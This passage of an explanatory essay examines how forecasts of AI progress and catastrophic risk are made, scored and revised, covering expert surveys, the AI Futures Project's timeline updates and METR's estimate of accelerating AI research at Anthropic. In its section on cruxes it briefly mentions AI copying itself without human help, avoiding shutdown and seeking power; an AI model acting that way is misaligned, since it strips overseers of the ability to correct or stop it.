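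We would learn almost nothing about epidemic risk even from that comparison, because a year without a large human-caused epidemic is almost equally likely under either forecast. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%.

### Whether people revise as they said they would

Organisers can check much sooner whether people revise their estimates as they said they would. The institute told TIME it planned to survey the same experts again. A later survey of a different panel gives a first hint of what the institute might find.

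In August 2025, four months after o3's result, the non-profit Active Site approached the institute about forecasts for a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps beginners do laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey that followed, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the trial's results, the respondents gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

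That is the same as the first panel's baseline, although AI had since met the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5%. The second survey even used a broader definition, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps many members of the second panel didn't know about o3's result, or thought that new safeguards had offset it. The second panel also had different members and a larger share of superforecasters, though superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in the first study. People may also overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds. The planned repeat survey could distinguish between some of these explanations.

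Most of the panel, however, overestimated how well beginners would do in the trial itself. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners with only internet access would complete three core tasks, as would 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

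Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

The panel also gave conditional forecasts for a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of beginners with language models succeeded and only 5% of the others did, its median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half of those with language models succeeded, it would be 1.3%. So the second panel's estimate would approach the 1.5% that the first panel had given for success on a written test only if AI greatly improved beginners' practical work.

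*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the idea from a few possible results to a whole range. Experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate how each part of a risk model would change with AI's abilities. The model can then give a risk estimate as soon as a new system's test scores arrive, but the experts still have to guess how much each ability matters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking such estimates against real outcomes as a key unsolved problem.

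### Choosing which future evidence to ask about

A panel can't answer a conditional question about every possible event, so organisers need a way to choose which events to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute developed one in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project ran in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

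The 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, initially gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median of 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The typical sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

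The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The institute rated each question by its *value of information*, which is how much one person expects the answer to change their estimate, and its *value of discrimination*, which is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people who disagree.

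Suppose the question is whether some dangerous ability will appear by 2030, and two invented participants answer as follows.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ability appears | 40% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe today | 20% | 0.12% |
| Risk if the ability appears | 32% | 1% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 12% | 0.07% |

A simple way to measure the value of information is by the expected squared change in a forecaster's estimate. The concerned participant's estimate has a 40% chance of rising by 12 points and a 60% chance of falling by 8 points, which gives 0.4 × 0.12² + 0.6 × 0.08² = 0.0096. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would move the estimate to 0% or 100%, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The question is worth 6% as much as the oracle. In the real project, at least half of each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much as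 an oracle, by the institute's own measure.

Discrimination works differently, because a coherent forecaster expects their own estimate to stay the same on average. The sceptic gives the ability a 5% chance of appearing, and so expects the concerned participant's estimate to fall to 13% on average (0.05 × 32% + 0.95 × 12%). The concerned participant expects the sceptic's estimate to rise, but only to about 0.4%. Each expects the other to move closer, but if the ability does appear, the gap between them will grow from about 20 points to 31.

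One of the best questions asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of real participants, the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. Theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded most sceptics, but a demonstration might. Several more years without such abilities would reassure the concerned group.

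Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities turned out to be weak cruxes, though people often argue about them. The groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways.

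Participants rated the questions using their own probabilities, so the ranking can miss important events that they wrongly consider unlikely. For example, the calculation above makes the virology result worth only 0.25% as much as an oracle for the expert who gave it a 5% chance. If that expert had given it a 15% chance, with the same 0.3% and 1.5%, it would have been worth more than three times as much. This is one reason to look separately for unlikely events that would cause large revisions, as the institute has suggested.

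### Estimates without a single probability

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) objects to relying on single probabilities when there is so little evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he uses a die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

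If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Lohn calls the share of sides known to have a star, 1/6, the Belief. He calls the share that could have one, 4/6, the Plausibility, since only two sides are definitely blank. The gap between the two, 3/6, is the share of the die you know nothing about.

An expert can describe a risk in the same way, by dividing 100% into evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance. In Lohn's scheme, the probability is the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against together. Two experts could then both give the 1.5% epidemic risk and mean very different things:

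- One has 1.5% for, 98.5% against and no ignorance. The Plausibility is 1.5%.
- The other has 0.15% for, 9.85% against and 90% ignorance. The Plausibility is about 90%.

Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, where the two groups' starting estimates differed by a factor of 250. Both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, and disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't think they did, since the concerned group had positive reasons to expect extinction, but nobody asked participants the questions that would settle it.

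Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives 3% and 32%. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. Pooling ordinary probabilities also requires assumptions about how experts' evidence overlaps, but Lohn's method also requires choosing how to handle conflicts between experts.

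The main reply is that people choosing between policies need estimates they can compare. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* points out that tests of AI models don't show how much the overall risk would rise, and uses historical cases and expert elicitation to turn test results into risk estimates. If safeguards really did lower the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, they would prevent at least 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year. An official could compare that with the benefits of spending the same money on hospitals.

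The official can't make that comparison with a Belief of 0.15% and a Plausibility of 90%. If the official treats them as the lowest and highest possible probabilities, which Lohn says isn't always appropriate, the expected deaths from an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people range from 150 to 90,000 a year. Almost any policy could look either worthwhile or wasteful, depending on which number in that range the official uses.

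Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the risk and how strong it is against it. Conditional forecasts can reveal some of the same information. If two experts both put the risk at 0.3%, but one would move to 1.5% after a single test result and the other to 0.35%, an official should expect the first estimate to change more.

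## Annual forecasts left fixed and quarterly forecasts revised

Few forecasters say in advance how each possible result would change their minds. Most either fix a forecast at a deadline and wait for the outcome, or revise it when they think the evidence calls for it. A fixed forecast is easy to score but becomes outdated. Revising it avoids this, but the forecaster can change the method, the milestone and the date at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the evidence contributed.

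The AI Futures Project publishes revised forecasts every few months. It has also worked with AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on a yearly survey with a fixed closing date.

### A yearly survey open to anyone

The survey for 2025 covered AI test scores, AI companies' revenue and how prominent AI would become as a public issue. The survey for 2026 added questions about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, and respondents could answer whichever questions they liked. For each 2025 question, the organisers pooled the answers by taking the median of the forecasters' individual medians.

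According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the pooled forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public concern. The test score forecasts were much more accurate than those in the 2022 tournament, though forecasters were predicting only one year ahead instead of three.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the 2025 survey was open, and the organisers gave the 138 people who had already answered a separate ranking from the 275 who answered later. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st overall and 8th in the early group. Seven early respondents and 33 late ones therefore ranked above him, which is 5% of the early group and 12% of the late group. If timing made no difference, a split this favourable to late answers would happen about 2% of the time. Seeing the o3 announcement before answering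 probably helped. But people who answer late may differ in other ways, and Kokotajlo's rank is an arbitrary cutoff for comparing the groups.

Two of his colleagues finished 10th and 16th out of 413. All three did well at forecasting AI scores on a test of hacking skills, which rose faster than the pooled forecast. They did worst on questions about software engineering and AI research tasks, where they expected more progress than there was. The AI Futures Project lists only staff who agreed to share their names. Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, kept his own forecasts anonymous.

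The typical respondent also expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Respondents who expected this by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. A year of roughly correct forecasts about test scores therefore gives no reason to prefer 2030 to 2045, although the project remarked that it would naively suggest 2030 is on track.

The revenue error may come partly from adding up companies that grow at different speeds. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with 80% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 20% and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold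 in the first year (0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 10). The faster company then has 42% of the revenue, so the total grows 6.2-fold in the second year, although neither company has sped up. A forecaster who assumed the total would keep growing 4.8-fold would guess too low.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

The survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that doubled METR's longest time horizon, came out in February.

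Ajeya Cotra had published her own forecasts for the year on 14 January. The longest 50% time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought growth might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

After METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, the horizon had to double only once more in ten months to reach her median forecast. In a follow-up on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. At METR's trend since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days), the horizon would grow from 12 hours to only about 60 by then, so her new guess assumed faster growth as well as a higher starting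 point.

Because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain, Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

METR's staff had made similar forecasts before her. They were polled informally when the longest horizon under discussion was 2 hours and 42 minutes. A dozen of them gave an average 68% chance that the 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. If their pooled forecast was lognormal, its median was about 22 hours. One reader objected that this forecast was far above the trend, but it soon looked low.

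The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable number. That caution was sensible because METR has warned about values above 16 hours, so a forecast of 22 or 24 hours may never be clearly resolved.

In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored her ten other January forecasts about AI abilities, with help from two AI models. In each of five areas, she had given an easier task an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and a harder task a 20% chance. By August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. She counted one harder task, writing a publishable mathematics paper, as done in spirit, because AI had found new proofs but might not be able to write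 them up well enough. Nobody had reported an AI planning a whole wedding.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her conclusion rests mainly on mathematics, where AI was well ahead of her forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. The number of tasks completed is weaker evidence. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August at an even pace. It had completed between two and four by then, depending on how strictly one reads the definitions.

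### Three revisions by the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Its April and August medians were for the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November it focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

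| Update | New evidence | Main change to the forecasting method | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | METR's new set of tasks; results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | Time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5 | Coder: late 2029 → mid-2028 | Coder: early 2032 → mid-2030 |
| 16 August | Surveys of how much AI speeds up coding; company revenue | Two more ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires | Coder: November 2027 | Coder: January 2030 |
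| 10 November | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic | Keep only simulated futures that match the estimate | Researcher: end of 2028 → 2027 | Researcher: about 2030 → 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists two important changes for April. One is the faster doubling time. The other is that Kokotajlo reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

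By simple arithmetic, the shorter doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the time saved, and the lower horizon requirement accounts for the rest. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, would take 12.3 doublings. That is 68 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 49 at Kokotajlo's new figure of 4 months. Reducing the requirement to one working year brings the total to 43 months. The project's forecasting model gives earlier dates because it lets growth accelerate.

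Part of April's revision came from a change in measurement, because METR's new tasks gave a faster trend than the old ones. The forecasts would therefore have moved somewhat even if no company had released anything. The remaining evidence was that new models stayed on the faster trend instead of falling back to the slower one.

By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast with AI. The method assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

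months until an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey, and using that figure would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would delay the date to May 2029.

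Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the inputs depend heavily on judgement. For example, the employee surveys, corrected for an unusually strong model, suggested that uplift doubled about every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

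### How a faster pace at Anthropic became a forecast for 2027

On 5 November, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It based this estimate on internal data and interviews with staff. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used the estimate to bring their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but considered these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

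Their reasoning starts with how fast test scores rose. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR's overall judgement was a factor of about 2, and it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

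METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get close to their figure is to raise the overall factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

This surprised the group. Even Kokotajlo's model-based August forecast, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

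The group's model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about matters such as how quickly AI gets better at research. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and then looked at when those futures produced a Superhuman AI Researcher. They compared the result with simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
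|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extending growth in the speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 |

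When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the full model gave a later date than February. They all ended up thinking that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

Keeping only the matching futures treats the 1.7 as known, although it comes from an uncertain estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is really that large, and thinks METR's report is six times as likely in that case as otherwise. Her probability should rise to 20%. To reach 80%, she would have to think the report 96 times as likely. The authors could reply that they now distrust the model that produced the 4%, and that other evidence also influenced them, but the February date comes from the same model, using only its rarest futures.

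The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, so it can't be scored if someone does. A slowdown was a real possibility in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow its work, and the forecasters themselves wanted a pause. If, for example, a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and no chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, then the overall probability is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

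### The evidence that outsiders couldn't check

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say whether a conclusion depended on removed material, and Anthropic allowed it to publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside forecaster therefore could not repeat the analysis and had to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

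Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

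The public figures are also consistent with a much smaller acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, or because Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. If 1.4 were the right overall factor and AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

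Employees' reports point to far larger gains but are hard to convert into a rate of progress. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had said a few months earlier. Models were improving only about twice as fast. Employees may overestimate their gains, or other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to run, may slow progress.

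Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. One of his objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that the company hadn't simply sped up the growth in computing power used to train its models. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks an increase in that is a likely cause.

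His other objection concerns the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that outperforms experts at almost everything. People who expect that step to take a long time usually argue that AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its report shouldn't change their minds about that step. The objection is stronger against the 35–65% forecast than against the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

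*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some evidence of slower progress. It reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027, the project's earlier scenario, would suggest. It uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures. The two sets of results may therefore reflect a difference between companies as well as one between tests and ordinary work.

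### Whether the revisions were too slow or too large

Three moves in a row towards earlier dates don't show that the forecasters were updating too slowly, because the previous large change had been towards later dates. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, largely because the authors had come to expect smaller research speed-ups before full automation. METR's report challenged that assumption eleven months later.

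The rule that forecasters should expect no change in their forecasts on average applies to probabilities and expected values but not to median dates. To apply it, we need the probability of a fixed event, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of one by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which suggests roughly 20% by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher normally comes later, so his probability of one by that date was probably lower, but three months later it was above 50%.

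If a coherent forecaster's probability is 20%, the chance that it will ever reach 50% is at most 20/50, or 40%. Lifland's jump was therefore large but well within what this rule allows. One jump couldn't show incoherence anyway. A better test would cover dozens of events with fixed dates, and the project would have to record its probability for each event at every update.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people revised their forecasts late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. He also notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If he is right, the August forecasts were already out of date in September, and part of November's revision was a response to older evidence. He still considers the new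 dates somewhat too early, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

Once the outcome is known, a forecaster should be marked down for revising late. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for ten months and 90% for the last two, and it happens. The final forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but the average over the year is (10 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.01)/12, or about 0.54. Someone who said 50% in January and never revised it would get a better score of 0.25. Regular updating is useful only if the forecaster revises early enough, so a fair comparison with a fixed survey must include the periods between updates.

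Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" among users of the public forecasting site Metaculus moved later, whereas in April Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates earlier. The milestones differ, and the Metaculus figure came before METR's report, so the forecasts don't directly disagree about the same evidence.

A median date can also move later simply because time passes without the event happening. In the earlier example of an event with a 10% chance of happening each month, the median is always about 6.6 months away, because 0.9^6.6 is about 0.5. After eleven months of waiting, the median date is therefore eleven months later. A smaller shift would mean that other news had made the event seem closer. The crowd may also have included different people by July.

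### Benjamin Todd's scores for several groups

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compares forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by taking whatever the executives predicted for six months' time and expecting it in six to 18 months, though a range that wide makes it easy to be right.

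Todd acknowledges his errors and describes his LEAP forecasts as rushed. He predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, forecasting six hours for the end of 2026 when most of the panel expected about three.

He gives two reasons for his early misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought about gains in test scores as points added, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts improved.

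The biggest surprises were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027.

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many of them concern test scores, mathematics and revenue, which are closely related because the same improved models raise all three. A different selection could look less one-sided. The pooled AI Digest forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores, and its respondents expected more public concern than there was. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

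One of the underestimates Todd lists may come from a bad baseline. Most LEAP respondents expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But the organisers had told respondents that the starting value was 2.0%, and later revised it to 4.1%. Respondents therefore expected the share to double. If the same method produced the 4.1% and 5.7% figures, the share grew by only about 40%, so respondents overestimated its growth.

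Todd's figures can also differ from other accounts of the same question. He reports that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro reached 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gave 33% for GPT-5.2 on one set of hard problems. The panel's forecast was too low by either figure, but it is unclear by how much.

The timing of his review creates a more serious bias. Todd published it in October, and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast that the record has already passed is certainly too low, but one that it hasn't reached might still prove accurate, so anyone who scores the forecasts early will find underestimates before overestimates. Todd admits that his forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might be too high, but nobody could mark it wrong in October.

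## Delphi panels of people and of language models

In a Delphi study, participants see the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran one on the risks of AI in late 2025, with 272 experts and three rounds over three months. Other researchers have replaced the experts with language models, which cuts the time to minutes. That would solve the problem of stale forecasts only if the models' estimates were good enough to use.

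### Three rounds on 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Some experts had nominated themselves, and the organisers accept that these experts may worry more about AI than their colleagues do.

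For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to areas such as privacy and democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks and then assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

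The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the organisers showed experts histograms of the group's ratings, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments. A language model had written at least some of the summaries. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which they could keep or change. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

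On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new measures were taken. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
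| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

### What a 10% chance means here

The count of 18 depends on where the organisers set the threshold. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the threshold.

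The 18 figures also can't be added up. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the other catastrophes could happen only together with the most likely one, the chance would be 21.5%, the same as for that one alone. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined risk, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

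The definition covers very different events. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as the same level of harm values a death at $100,000, so most of a 10% estimate could refer to financial losses. It is also unclear how experts counted losses that build up over time. One wrote that even with pragmatic measures it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which is catastrophic if experts add up the years and falls in a gap between two levels if they don't. (The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.)

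The 2022 tournament's much lower estimates don't directly contradict these, because the tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least 800 million deaths. Its participants put the chance of that happening by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%.

MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks the paper cites for this are guidelines for dams. Engineers can check dam estimates against a long record of failures, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as a summary of beliefs, from specialists with no track record in forecasting. The figures are a good reason to investigate these risks, but a rule written for dams may not suit them.

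### Better information or conformity

Saeri and colleagues report final ratings rather than how the ratings changed between rounds, so we can't tell how much the experts converged on the chance of catastrophe. Their data are public, so anyone could measure the convergence if the files link each person's answers across rounds.

Even a clear narrowing would be hard to interpret, partly because 58 people left the panel. Suppose eight experts answer 10% and two answer 60%, for an average of 20%. If the two leave before the last round, the average falls to 10% and everyone remaining agrees, although nobody has changed their mind. The rounds also spanned three months of AI news, and the study had no comparison group that revised without seeing other people's answers.

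In their comments, some experts exchanged information and questioned the definitions. One was surprised that so few colleagues saw a high risk of toxic content in arts and recreation, and linked to a news investigation of Meta's chatbots. Another, replying to two colleagues' comments, asked whether "harm" meant all the harm involving AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it.

The experts also still disagreed about which risks mattered most. When they each chose the three that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of lists.

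The experts agreed more on who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. They gave these ratings on a five-point scale, and the organisers declared a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement gives 50% instead of 60%.) The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the definition of consensus. A median at the top of the scale, unlike one in the middle, means that at least half of the experts chose that exact answer, which nearly guarantees the second condition.

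### What the delay before publication cost

The paper came out about six months after the last round. By then, the experts' probabilities were out of date for two reasons, one that would raise them and one that would lower them.

By June 2026, nine months of the five-year period had passed without a catastrophe. A constant risk that adds up to 10% over 60 months comes to 8.6% over the remaining 51, so the passage of time alone could have brought several risks below the 10% threshold.

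The other is that AI had improved quickly. Between January and May 2026, METR's longest 50% time horizon rose from about five hours to 17. During the study, one expert supported a high estimate by predicting that AI would complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would reach 40 hours in about five months, before the end of 2026. METR doesn't trust its measurements at that length, and the expert may have had a success rate higher than 50% in mind. Still, someone who had relied on that argument would have had reason to raise their estimate before the paper appeared.

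### Replacing the experts with language models

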